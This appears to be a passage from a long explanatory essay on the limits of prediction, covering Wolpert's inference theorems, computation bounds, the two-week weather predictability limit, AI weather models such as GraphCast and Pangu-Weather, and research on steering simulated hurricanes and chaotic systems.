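In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert turned this kind of reasoning into theorems about any physical device that predicts, observes or remembers. The definition of such an inference device, restated in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017), starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. In each history u, the device has a setup X(u), which includes the question someone asks it, and a conclusion Y(u), which is yes or no. The device can infer a fact about the universe if, for each possible value of that fact, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "does the fact have this value?"

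No device can infer every fact. One fact it cannot infer is the opposite of its own conclusion. When asked whether that opposite is "yes", the device is wrong if it concludes yes, because the opposite is then no, and wrong if it concludes no, because the opposite is then yes. The proof assumes nothing about chaos, quantum mechanics or computing power, and holds whatever the laws of physics are. It does require that the device and its answer are part of the universe in question, and that the answer must be guaranteed correct. Wolpert also proved that no universe can contain more than one "strong" inference device, the counterpart of a universal Turing machine.

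Wolpert says these theorems show, in a limited sense, that Laplace was wrong. They exclude a device inside the universe that is certain to answer every question about it correctly. But they are compatible with a device that is right 999 times in 1,000, and with one that never errs about eclipses. The fact used in the proof also has no practical interest.

### How much computation the universe allows

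Physics also limits the total amount of computation. A system's energy limits how many elementary operations it can perform per second, and the amount of information it can store is limited too. Lloyd (2002) used such limits to calculate, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since its beginning, on 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity is included. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* puts the total for all human-made computers at about 10³⁰ operations, an estimate that dates from 2007.

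Lloyd's figures are also the minimum needed to simulate the entire universe, so no computer that uses only part of the universe could reproduce its whole history in full detail. The figures rule out many exhaustive searches too. A row of 400 cells has 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, possible states. Its fate is decidable in principle, but going through every state would take more operations than the universe could have performed so far.

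The bound is much less restrictive when a task doesn't require exhaustive search. Running Rule 30 for n steps takes n² updates, so 10¹²⁰ operations would be enough for about 10⁶⁰ steps. The bound is irrelevant when there is a good formula, as there is for the number of black cells in Rule 22. Counting the ones in a binary number about 400 digits long gives that number after 10¹²⁰ steps.

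## Weather forecasting: how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted

Weather is hard to forecast because the atmosphere magnifies small errors, as in pinball, and because working out its next state takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, as in a large cellular automaton. The accuracy of forecasts is well documented, because forecasters make predictions every day and soon find out whether they were right. Since the 1960s, meteorologists have usually put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. In 2026, two researchers used an AI weather model to challenge that figure.

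### Lorenz's rounded numbers

In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson published an attempt to calculate by hand how a weather pattern had developed. The result looked nothing like real weather. Computers took over the arithmetic in the 1950s, but some scientists doubted that they would do much better. According to the American Institute of Physics, Norbert Wiener expected the effects of small details to grow and ruin any such calculation. Philip Thompson, a pioneer of computer forecasting, estimated in 1956 that forecasts could never be accurate more than about two weeks ahead. Most scientists instead attributed the limits of forecasting to the computers, which have to divide the air into a simplified grid.

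Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discovered by accident in 1961 how much small errors can grow in a weather model. He wanted to continue an earlier run of a simple model and typed in the numbers from a printout. The computer worked to six decimal places but the printout showed only three, so the two runs started with differences only from the fourth decimal place on. After about a month of simulated time, their weather was quite different. The starting differences were far smaller than the many small disturbances that real air undergoes from minute to minute.

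Lorenz (1963) showed in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* that a system that stays within bounds but never repeats itself is ordinarily unstable in the same way as his weather model. The weather never repeats itself exactly, so it too must be unstable. But as Lorenz (1982) pointed out, this does not establish how soon a forecast must fail.

### Why smaller errors buy less and less time

In the 1963 model, as with the bead in the stirred dish, better measurements can extend the forecast without limit. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains that the model's equations leave out how air motions of different sizes affect one another. Lorenz made a stronger argument in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969). He considered fluids that, like the atmosphere, have motions of many sizes, from gusts to storms a thousand kilometres across.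 He proposed that some of these fluids follow fixed rules yet look to any observer exactly like fluids governed by chance.

The reason is that small eddies change faster than large ones. An error in a small eddy soon makes that eddy unpredictable, then disturbs the next larger ones, and so on upwards. In ordinary turbulence, the typical wind speed in an eddy is proportional to the cube root of its size L. The time τ that the eddy takes to turn over is its size divided by its speed:

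τ ∝ L / L^(1/3) = L^(2/3)

Halving the size therefore multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

Some invented figures show what follows. Suppose an error needs 24 hours to spread from eddies 500 kilometres across to eddies 1,000 kilometres across. It then needs about 15 hours to get from 250 to 500 kilometres, and 9.5 hours from 125 to 250. A forecaster who knows everything larger than 125 kilometres exactly has about 49 hours before the 1,000-kilometre pattern is lost. If the forecaster also knew every smaller eddy, down to the tiniest, the total would be

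24 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 24 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 65 hours

All that extra measurement extends the forecast by only 16 hours. Unlike with the bead, each improvement adds less time than the one before, and the total is finite. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, argue that Lorenz used "butterfly effect" to mean this absolute barrier, not the ordinary sensitivity to initial conditions in his 1963 model.

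The limit on prediction depends on how the wind's energy is spread over motions of different sizes. If small eddies have much less energy than in the example, they turn over no faster than large ones, so the terms of the sum stop shrinking and the limit disappears.

Lorenz's 1969 model was also crude. According to Rotunno and Snyder's *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion*, the main objection is that it combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with the energy pattern of ordinary turbulence. It also had no friction and left out the process that creates storms in the middle latitudes. Durran and Gingrich (2014) raised a different doubt after finding that, in forecasts of two winter storms, the starting errors were greatest at the largest scales. This suggests that large-scale errors often spoil a regional forecast even without errors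 from the smallest eddies.

### Where the two weeks came from

Meteorologists usually measure the limit of prediction with paired simulations. They run a model twice from almost identical starting states, treat one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast, and record the difference between them each day. The forecast reaches its limit when the runs differ as much as two randomly chosen states of the weather. Because both runs use the same model, this method removes model error. It shows how far ahead a forecaster with a perfect model could predict, provided that errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere.

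The two-week figure comes from a 1966 report by a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney, which put the limit at about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen and colleagues, 2024) traces the figure to a model from the University of California, Los Angeles, in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks, so the figure fits a starting error of about a seventh of the maximum. A starting error half as large would have given a limit of 19 days.

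Other early estimates were often longer. In one set of the panel's own runs, predictability ran out after 19 to 29 days, depending on the form of the starting error. *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR* includes a first-hand account of a similar experiment, in which a modeller showed Charney a plot of errors that levelled off after three to four weeks. Lorenz tried to avoid models by searching past weather maps for pairs of similar days and measuring how quickly the weather diverged afterwards. The records were too short to contain any close pairs, so Lorenz extrapolated, and estimated that small differences double in less than three days. Shen and colleagues also quote Lorenz's conclusion that the range was "perhaps three weeks", which came with a warning about its many assumptions. They regard the two-week limit as a reasonable extrapolation from early models,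 not as fundamental physics.

In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) estimated this limit using the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), with a grid spacing of 9 kilometres. They ran ten 20-day simulations from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. With starting errors as large as ECMWF's real ones, the simulations became as different from each other as randomly chosen weather states after 10 to 12 days. With errors a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days.

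The ordinary forecast from 24 December 2015 missed a severe cold spell in northern Europe in early January 2016. When researchers changed the starting state by a tenth of the usual uncertainty, the forecast for the same day in January showed slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures were actually normal or a little above.

An equation that goes back to Lorenz fitted the growth of the errors surprisingly well:

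dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a share of its maximum, and the second bracket stops the growth when ε reaches 1. In the first bracket, αε is ordinary chaotic growth, which is proportional to the error already present. The constant β stands for the error that thunderstorms and other small, fast processes keep feeding into larger patterns, however good the starting state was. While ε is small, the solution is

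ε(t) = (ε₀ + β/α) · e^(αt) − β/α

where ε₀ is the starting error. Better measurements can shrink ε₀ towards zero, but β/α stays and does the same damage as a starting error of that size. Even with a perfect start, the error reaches a tolerance Δ after a finite time:

T = (1/α) · ln(1 + αΔ/β)

With the values Zhang and colleagues fitted, cutting the starting error to a tenth of today's gave almost the same curve as cutting it to a ten-billionth of the maximum, so nearly all the available gain comes from the first tenfold improvement.

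The limit also depends on the size of the weather feature. Features smaller than 200 kilometres became unpredictable within 3 days, those smaller than 400 kilometres within 5 days, and those smaller than 1,000 kilometres within 10 days. Only the largest weather systems remain predictable for the full two weeks.

Žagar and Szunyogh questioned both the method and the experiments behind these results, and the *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) responds to them. Other paired simulations have given somewhat longer limits. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite work by Judt and Selz that used models detailed enough to represent storm clouds directly. In that work, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

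### From seven days to ten

Real forecasts also have model error, so their useful range is shorter. They are usually scored by anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted departures from normal for the time of year with the actual departures. A perfect forecast scores 1, and forecasters conventionally call a score of 0.6 or more useful. By this standard, according to Zhang and colleagues, ECMWF's forecasts were useful for about 7 days in the 1980s and about 10 days three decades later. Lorenz had expected roughly this improvement. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, he compared ECMWF forecasts for the same day made different numbers of days ahead, and concluded that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of 1982.

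Hurricane forecasts improved even faster. The US National Hurricane Center gained almost a day of warning per decade, and its five-day forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks in 2016 had smaller errors than its two-day forecasts in 1990.

Better observations, models and computing have all improved forecasts, but it is hard to separate their shares because each depends on the others. The effect of observations is clearest in the Southern Hemisphere, where weather stations are sparse. Forecasts there improved more than in the north once satellites covered the region densely. Forecasters could use these measurements because of better data assimilation, which needs a great deal of computing. Faster computers also made finer grids possible, and ECMWF's model now calculates the weather at more than 900 million points.

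A finer grid reduces model error but does not seem to move the limit of prediction. Zhang and colleagues could run only one pair of ten-day forecasts on an American model with a 3-kilometre grid, and errors grew much as they did in the 9-kilometre model. The remaining gain would have to come mainly from a more accurate starting state. They estimate that reducing the starting error by 20% would add one day to the forecast, 50% would add two, and 90% would add up to five.

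### Better starting states, found with hindsight

AI weather models are neural networks that predict a later state of the atmosphere from an earlier one without solving the equations of physics. Developers train them on about forty years of past weather, usually from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the global weather from observations and a model. A trained network runs tens of thousands of times faster than a physics-based model and often makes better forecasts for up to ten days.

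A neural network also makes it easy to calculate how a small change in any input would affect the forecast. Vonich and Hakim used this to search for better starting states in GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind. They ran the forecast from the ERA5 state for a given date and compared it with the actual weather at every six-hour step. They then calculated which changes to the starting state would reduce the error, adjusted the state slightly in that direction, and repeated the process, typically a hundred times for each stretch of the forecast. The first stretch covered two days, and they lengthened it three days at a time.

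They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. The new starting states reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather. The anomaly correlation for the large-scale pressure pattern then stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and the forecasts remained measurably better than ordinary ones until day 33.

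The changes to the starting states were no larger than the typical errors in such states. They also made some physical sense, because on average they strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, which other research suggests is too weak in ERA5. But adding the average change to every starting state improved forecasts by only 1 to 2%, so almost all of the gain came from changes specific to each date.

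Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the search used the weather of the following weeks to choose the starting state. Later readings are especially useful for working out the starting state of a chaotic system. Under the doubling rule, a reading with twenty digits gives the first twenty digits of the starting number, and each later reading adds one more. The full record therefore gives the starting number far more precisely than an instrument could have measured it. Readings taken before the start contain none of these extra digits.

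Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that they have no way to find such good starting states in real time. But they claim that these states could hardly exist if small-scale errors made the large-scale weather unpredictable after two weeks. They think the atmosphere is probably predictable for at least 30 days at large scales, and that the smallest scales affect the larger ones only weakly.

The doubling rule shows a gap in this argument. If a coin toss after every doubling decides whether to add or subtract 0.001, the number becomes unpredictable after about ten steps, even for a forecaster who knows the starting value perfectly. But once the tosses are known, one can always find a starting number within 0.001 of the original from which the plain rule, without any tosses, stays within 0.001 of the real sequence for any number of steps. The small change at the start compensates for all the later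 tosses. A good starting state can therefore exist even if chance events ruin every real forecast. GraphCast may not behave like the doubling rule, but the existence of such states alone does not show that the atmosphere is predictable for 30 days.

A test with a second network also suggests that much of the improvement came from making up for GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim gave GraphCast's improved starting states to Pangu-Weather, which has a different design. If the states had only been closer to the truth, both networks should have improved by about the same amount. At best, on day four, Pangu-Weather's error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some forecasts became worse. Some of this difference arose because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the information in the new states.

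### Wrong start or wrong model?

Forecasters have long struggled to tell errors in the starting state from errors in the model, because either can mask the other. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) describes earlier attempts to separate them. One group identified the changes to the starting state that most improved a 48-hour forecast, but these often made the first 12 hours worse, which a true correction would not do. Others started one centre's model from another centre's estimate of the weather to see whether the errors came from the starting state or the model.

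In this second study, from November 2026, Vonich and Hakim altered GraphCast instead of the starting state. They fitted a small correction to the network separately for each of 36 dates in 2017, again using the weather that actually followed. Adjusting about 90,000 numbers, a quarter of one per cent of the network's total, cut the error at day ten by 86%. Changing the starting state did about as well for the same dates. Over the whole ten days, the error fell by 76% with a slightly larger correction to the model, 79% with a changed starting state, and 80% with both.

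An inaccurate starting state or a flawed model could explain the same forecast errors, and a good fit in one network cannot show which explanation is right. Vonich and Hakim therefore used a second network, Pangu-Weather, to check changes made with GraphCast. At each step of the search, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both networks' forecasts. If it improved only GraphCast's, they rejected it and altered GraphCast instead. The table gives the average reduction in error over ten days for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of the large-scale weather pattern.

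| What they changed | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, without the referee | 79% | 14% |
| Starting state, with the referee | 31% | 21% |
| Starting state and model, with the referee | 75% | – |

With the referee, the starting states helped GraphCast much less and Pangu-Weather somewhat more, so the gap between the networks shrank from 64 percentage points to 10. The part of the change to the starting state that remains is more likely to be a real correction of the ERA5 estimate. It accounts for well under half of the original improvement in GraphCast.

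Even this smaller gain needs some caution, because both networks learned from ERA5 and checking one against the other can miss any fault they share. The check also used the weather that followed each forecast, so this method cannot improve a live forecast either. When the correction to GraphCast was used without its matching starting state, it improved the first day's forecast by 7% but made the fifth day's 9% worse, so it is not a general repair. Vonich and Hakim think the correction may partly be overfitting, meaning that it reproduces the details of one stretch of weather without capturing any lasting rule.

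### AI models without the butterfly effect

Paired runs of an AI model, though they take little computing, would give a misleading measure of the limit, because these models lack the fast growth of small errors that Lorenz described in 1969 as an extra barrier to prediction. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with physics-based ones. In the physics-based models, the tiniest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models, errors of all sizes grew exponentially at the same moderate rate, which is the kind of chaos Lorenz described in 1963.

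Neural networks can also calculate past weather from present weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to calculate yesterday's weather from today's, and these gave useful results for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. A physics-based model cannot run backwards in this way. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences as time runs forwards, so reversing them magnifies those differences rapidly and the calculation breaks down.

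The researchers attribute both oddities to coarse-graining. The training data leave out small, fast motions, so the network learns only their average effect on the larger weather and is not exposed to the errors they produce. To test this, they trained twelve networks of the same design on data of varying completeness from Lorenz's simplified model of the atmosphere, which had 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast well, ran backwards and had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables had fast error growth resembling the butterfly effect and broke down when run backwards, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

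Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. Its four separate networks step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Used alone, the 24-hour network made useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0 days. Small errors also grew much faster in the 1-hour network. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with Lorenz's simplified atmosphere, because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day and each run adds error. The 1-hour network also produced some physically unrealistic weather near the poles.

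These findings help explain how AI models learned to forecast the weather from forty years of past data alone, which many experts had thought impossible. One earlier estimate was that this would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed that a forecaster has to find a past day closely resembling the present one, but a network can learn smooth, large-scale rules that apply on many different days.

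Newer models have not clearly recovered the missing effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four machine learning ensemble models against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over five days from a single date in June 2021. The four were GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines physical equations with a neural network. In all four, uncertainty spread from smaller to larger scales, as it should, and its growth at the largest scales looked realistic.

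At a scale of about 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM-ENS started with far too little uncertainty, which did not then grow rapidly as expected. The other three models started with uncertainty already near its maximum at that scale, so the test could not show whether small errors would have grown quickly in them. None of these three properly reproduced the transfer of energy from small motions to larger ones seen in the physics-based ensemble, and in GenCast and AIFS-ENS energy built up at small scales.

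Rounding, which first led Lorenz to discover chaos, complicates such experiments. Graphics chips can save time by calculating with fewer digits, which adds tiny random errors at every step. In several AI models, what looked like the butterfly effect was partly or wholly this numerical noise, and it shrank or disappeared when researchers ran the same models on ordinary processors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore checked that two runs of Pangu-Weather from exactly the same state stayed identical. In Vonich and Hakim's search for starting states, the usual 32-bit numbers limited useful fitting to about 14 days, because longer forecasts needed finer adjustments than such numbers can represent. Rounding matters much less in everyday forecasting, because errors in the measured state of the atmosphere are far larger.

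### Whether the limit has moved

None of this work extends the two-week limit for a forecaster who has only the observations made so far. Useful forecasts of individual weather systems still reach about ten days ahead, and the AI models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested did no better. Adding several more days would require a much more accurate estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and more computing can improve that estimate only by extracting more information from the measurements. The same problem would limit calculations of how best to steer the weather with small pushes.

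Less specific forecasts can reach further ahead. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that ensembles keep some skill for about 23 days, because averaging many forecasts removes much of the random error. Lorenz wrote that some elements of the weather are predictable more than a month ahead, especially those linked to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues see much less scope for improving thunderstorm forecasts, even with nearly perfect initial conditions.

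The new results are most useful to researchers who study past weather. They may be able to use the later record to correct old estimates of the atmosphere, find regions where the observations are biased, and distinguish a model's errors from errors in its starting data.

The evidence that a limit exists is stronger than the evidence that it is two weeks. Estimates from physics-based models range from about two to three weeks, and all depend on how strongly small motions disturb large ones in those models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that an AI model that disagrees with a physics-based one is not necessarily wrong. Forecasts made without hindsight could settle the matter. If someone found starting states using only earlier observations, and forecasts from those states stayed useful for three or four weeks, the limit would be longer for everyone.

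## Weather control: proposals, simulations and field trials

If small errors in a weather forecast grow into large ones, a small push on the atmosphere should grow in the same way. People have hoped to use this to control the weather since computer forecasting began. *Can We Control the Weather?* (ThatsMaths, 2022) reports that John von Neumann listed weather modification among the possible results when he applied for funding for the first computer forecasts, which ran on the ENIAC in 1950.

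A well-known saying sums up von Neumann's hope: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces the wording not to von Neumann but to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who was recalling a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. The idea is that people can predict a stable process because small errors have little effect, and can steer an unstable one because small pushes have large effects.

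The methods in von Neumann's 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, relied more on large interventions than on the atmosphere's sensitivity to small ones. He suggested spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over ice fields to make them absorb more sunlight and melt, at a cost similar to building a railway system. He thought people might also be able to weaken hurricanes. The main difficulty, in his view, was predicting the effects in detail, but he believed meteorologists would soon be able to do this. He expected intervention in the atmosphere within "a few decades". Almost seventy years later, Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues wrote in *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) that no study had succeeded in controlling severe weather in the real world.

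### Seeding hurricanes and clouds

On 16 September 1961, a crew flew eight canisters of silver iodide into Hurricane Esther to seed its eyewall, the ring of thunderstorms around the eye where the winds are strongest. After the seeding, a second aircraft measured less wind energy near the eyewall, according to *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025). The United States followed this with Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1981.

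Silver iodide makes supercooled water, which is still liquid below 0°C, freeze and release heat. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (Sawada, 2024) describes the plan, which was to use this heat to stimulate thunderstorms outside the eyewall. The new storms would compete with the eyewall and replace it with a wider ring, slowing the winds as a spinning skater slows by stretching out their arms.

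Crews from Project Stormfury seeded four hurricanes with silver iodide on eight days, and on four of those days the strongest winds fell by 10 to 30%. The project's scientists blamed the other four days on faulty seeding or unsuitable storms. In a 1985 history of the project, Hugh Willoughby and colleagues concluded that the weakening was probably natural. Observations of unseeded hurricanes had shown that many form a second, wider eyewall and weaken on their own, the same changes the project expected seeding to cause. Hurricanes also contain too little supercooled water, and too much natural ice, for seeding to have much effect.

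Eight days were far too few to tell the two explanations apart. For example, if a hurricane's winds naturally fell that much on one day in three, at least four days out of eight would have such a drop by chance about a quarter of the time.

The evidence is better for seeding ordinary clouds to produce more rain or snow, though the effect is small. Roy Rasmussen and colleagues reported in 2018 on a randomised trial in Wyoming. Researchers repeatedly chose one of two mountain ranges at random to seed and used the other for comparison. The seeded range received about 3% more snow, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The clearest physical evidence comes from three flights over Idaho in January 2017. Radar showed lines of snow that matched the aircraft's path, at times when little snow was falling naturally. Katja Friedrich and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the flights produced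 about 700,000 cubic metres of water in total.

The Idaho researchers could identify the snow produced by their seeding because it formed in zigzags, which natural snow doesn't do. When a hurricane weakens after seeding, there is no comparable sign that the seeding caused it. Seeding also works only in air that is already supersaturated. *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) gives this as the main reason for seeding's limited success in controlling the weather.

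### The control of chaos

Seeding does not deliberately exploit the atmosphere's sensitivity. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, worked out how to do this for simpler systems. A chaotic system keeps passing close to patterns that would repeat forever if it followed them exactly. These patterns are unstable, so it soon drifts away again. The method keeps it on one of them:

1. Record the system's behaviour and find some of the repeating patterns. This requires no equations.
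2. Choose the most useful pattern. Measure how quickly the system drifts away from it, and how the pattern moves when some adjustable setting changes slightly.
3. Wait until the system comes close to the pattern by itself.
4. Change the setting just enough to put the system on a path that leads back to the pattern. Measure again on the next pass and repeat.

The doubling rule gives a simple example. It takes 1/3 to 2/3, then to 4/3, which becomes 1/3 again once the whole-number part is dropped. If the number is slightly off, at 1/3 + e, the next value is 2/3 + 2e, and the error keeps doubling. A controller that subtracts 2e puts the number back on the cycle. If the largest permitted nudge is 0.001, the controller has to wait until the number comes within 0.0005 of 1/3 or 2/3, which takes about a thousand steps on average. With nudges ten times larger, the wait is about a hundred steps. Once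 the number is back on the cycle, the controller only has to correct for new disturbances and its own measurement errors.

Sensitivity is an advantage here. Ott and colleagues point out that small nudges produce only small changes in a system that isn't chaotic, but can hold a chaotic system in any of a large number of patterns. Random disturbances weaken the method. In their tests, noise occasionally knocked the system off its pattern, and it then wandered until it happened to come close again.

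Experiments soon confirmed the method, but *The Control of Dynamical Systems* was premature, at least for the weather, in concluding that "von Neumann's dream had become reality". The third step relies on the system returning close to an earlier state, and by the estimate in the previous section, it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find a past day closely resembling the present one. A weather controller therefore has to use a model to calculate the right nudge for each new state.

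### Moving a simulated hurricane

In 2002, the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed controlling the global weather with a series of small, precisely calculated changes. According to Time, he had the idea in 1977, when he was a graduate student learning about chaos. In *Using 4D-Var to Move a Simulated Tropical Cyclone in a Mesoscale Model*, Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner tested part of the proposal on a simulation of Hurricane Iniki, which killed six people in Hawaii in 1992.

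Researchers used a data assimilation technique to move a simulated hurricane. The technique normally looks for the smallest change to a model's starting state that makes the forecast fit later observations. They replaced the observations with an invented state in which the hurricane was about 100 kilometres further west six hours later, and the technique found changes to the starting state that moved the storm there.

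The changes affected every layer of the model and extended far from the storm. In similar later experiments, controlling a simulated hurricane still took a very large amount of energy, although the changes became smaller as the model's grid became finer. One suggested source of this energy was an orbiting solar power station that could heat the air precisely.

Hoffman and colleagues treated the unaltered simulation as reality, so their calculation began with perfect knowledge of the storm and the laws it followed. They called accurate forecasting a "necessary prerequisite" for real control. In one of their two cases, the unaltered simulation poorly matched Hurricane Iniki's actual track.

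### Control with imperfect measurements

Miyoshi and Sun removed one of these advantages. In their control simulation experiment, one simulation stands in for the real weather, and the controller receives only noisy measurements of it. They used Lorenz's 1963 model, which has just three variables. Its state circles one of two centres and switches between them at irregular intervals, tracing a shape like a butterfly's wings. They aimed to keep the state in one wing.

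Every eight time steps, the controller measures all three variables, each with a typical random error of 1.4. It combines these measurements with an ensemble of three forecasts to estimate the state with an error of 0.32. It then runs the three forecasts ahead. If any of them crosses to the other wing, the controller sets the direction of a nudge from the difference between one forecast that crosses and one that doesn't. It applies a nudge of fixed size at each of the seven steps before the next measurement.

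For each combination of settings, Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials, each lasting 8,000 steps, or a little over a hundred circuits of a wing. A trial succeeded only if the state never left its wing. The results below are for forecasts four circuits long, with nudges to all three variables.

| Size of each nudge | As a share of the measurement error | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.4% | 2 of 40 |
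| 0.03 | 2.1% | 39 of 40 |
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 39 of 40 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 33 of 40 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 21 of 40 |

Nudging a single variable by about 3% of the measurement error also worked. Nudges in random directions did not work, and larger nudges often did worse than small ones. At the smaller sizes, nudges made after a false alarm did no harm. Individual rounds of nudging often failed to prevent a crossing, and success depended on their combined effect.

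The controller also needed forecasts that were long enough. The state takes about 2.3 circuits on average to change wings, and control rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than 2.5 circuits. Nagai, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of an intervention strategy*, compared Miyoshi and Sun's procedure with model predictive control, a standard engineering method. This method searches for the series of future actions that gives the best result according to the model, carries out the first action, then measures and searches again. Under certain conditions, it succeeded more often and with less effort, particularly when forecasts were short. The need for long forecasts therefore came partly from how Miyoshi and Sun chose their nudges, and better computation can reduce it.

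Both methods, however, were tested in an unusually favourable setting. In Miyoshi and Sun's experiment, the forecasts used the same equations as the simulated weather, so there was no model error. Real forecasters have to estimate millions of variables with a model that is partly wrong.

### Drying the air around a cyclone

Sawada and colleagues moved this kind of experiment to a realistic weather model, as part of a Japanese programme that aims to reduce the intensity of heavy rainfall by 2050. They simulated an idealised tropical cyclone on a 5-kilometre grid covering an area 2,000 kilometres across. A controller used an ensemble of 100 forecasts to estimate the storm's state from noisy measurements. Every hour for three days, it forecast one hour ahead and calculated where to remove water vapour.

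The controller had the modest target of raising the air pressure at the centre of the storm, in the model's lowest layer, from about 955 to 960 hectopascals, since higher central pressure generally means weaker winds. The controller could remove vapour only from the lowest layer of air, within 500 kilometres of the centre. Sawada and colleagues also excluded the less effective locations, and repeated the experiment with increasingly strict limits.

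The controller mostly removed vapour about 250 kilometres from the centre, around the eyewall. Drier air weakened the eyewall's thunderstorms, which then released less heat to drive the storm. The cyclone weakened in every experiment except the one with the strictest limit. With fairly strict limits, the effect took more than a day to become clear.

The area treated at any one time could be smaller than 1,000 square kilometres. An earlier study of cooling the sea to weaken cyclones estimated that around 100,000 square kilometres would have to be cooled, and concluded that the idea was infeasible. Sawada and colleagues describe removing about half a gram of vapour per kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50%. That is still a large amount of water, roughly 300 grams above every square metre, or 300,000 tonnes over 1,000 square kilometres.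 The best place to remove it also changes as the storm develops.

A thin chemical film on the water can reduce evaporation by up to 50% in ideal conditions, but nobody knows whether it would work on a rough sea under a cyclone. Other features of the experiment also made control easier. It used measurements of wind, temperature and humidity at every second grid point in each direction, including height, with temperature errors of only 0.1°C, and the forecasts used the same model as the simulated storm. The experiment included only one storm, so the success rate is unknown. Sawada and colleagues say they aimed to offer a way to search for interventions and have not shown that cyclones are controllable.

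### Searching with AI weather models

Finding the right nudge can take a lot of computing. Ohtsuka and colleagues simulated a small rain cloud on a grid of 3,880 points and changed one point at a time to see how the rain responded. Each run took 4 seconds on an ordinary computer, so all the runs took about four hours. Finding a combination of changes that cut the rain by about 10% everywhere then took only seconds. A global model has hundreds of millions of points, and each run takes far longer. In 2025, *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* called solving for the time, place and size of a nudge in a full model of the atmosphere computationally impractical.

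AI weather models greatly reduce the computation needed for the search, as they did for Vonich and Hakim's search for better starting states. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used NeuralGCM to look for small changes that would turn an ordinary hurricane into a disaster. The purpose was to study possible extreme storms, but the calculation is the same as for control. Hakim and Agrawal started with Hurricane Fiona, which headed north towards Canada in 2022, and searched for changes that would produce a very deep storm, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, off the mid-Atlantic coast of the United States two days later.

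After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, Hakim and Agrawal had a starting state that was close to the real one but made the simulated Fiona turn sharply west. The storm's central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, compared with 976 in the ordinary forecast and 940 for Sandy. They then made 1,000 random changes of about the same size, and none produced a similar result. Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding atmosphere, and changes to the hurricane alone did little more than delay it. The model's grid was too coarse to represent the hurricane's core, but versions with finer grids produced a similar, slightly weaker storm from the same starting state.

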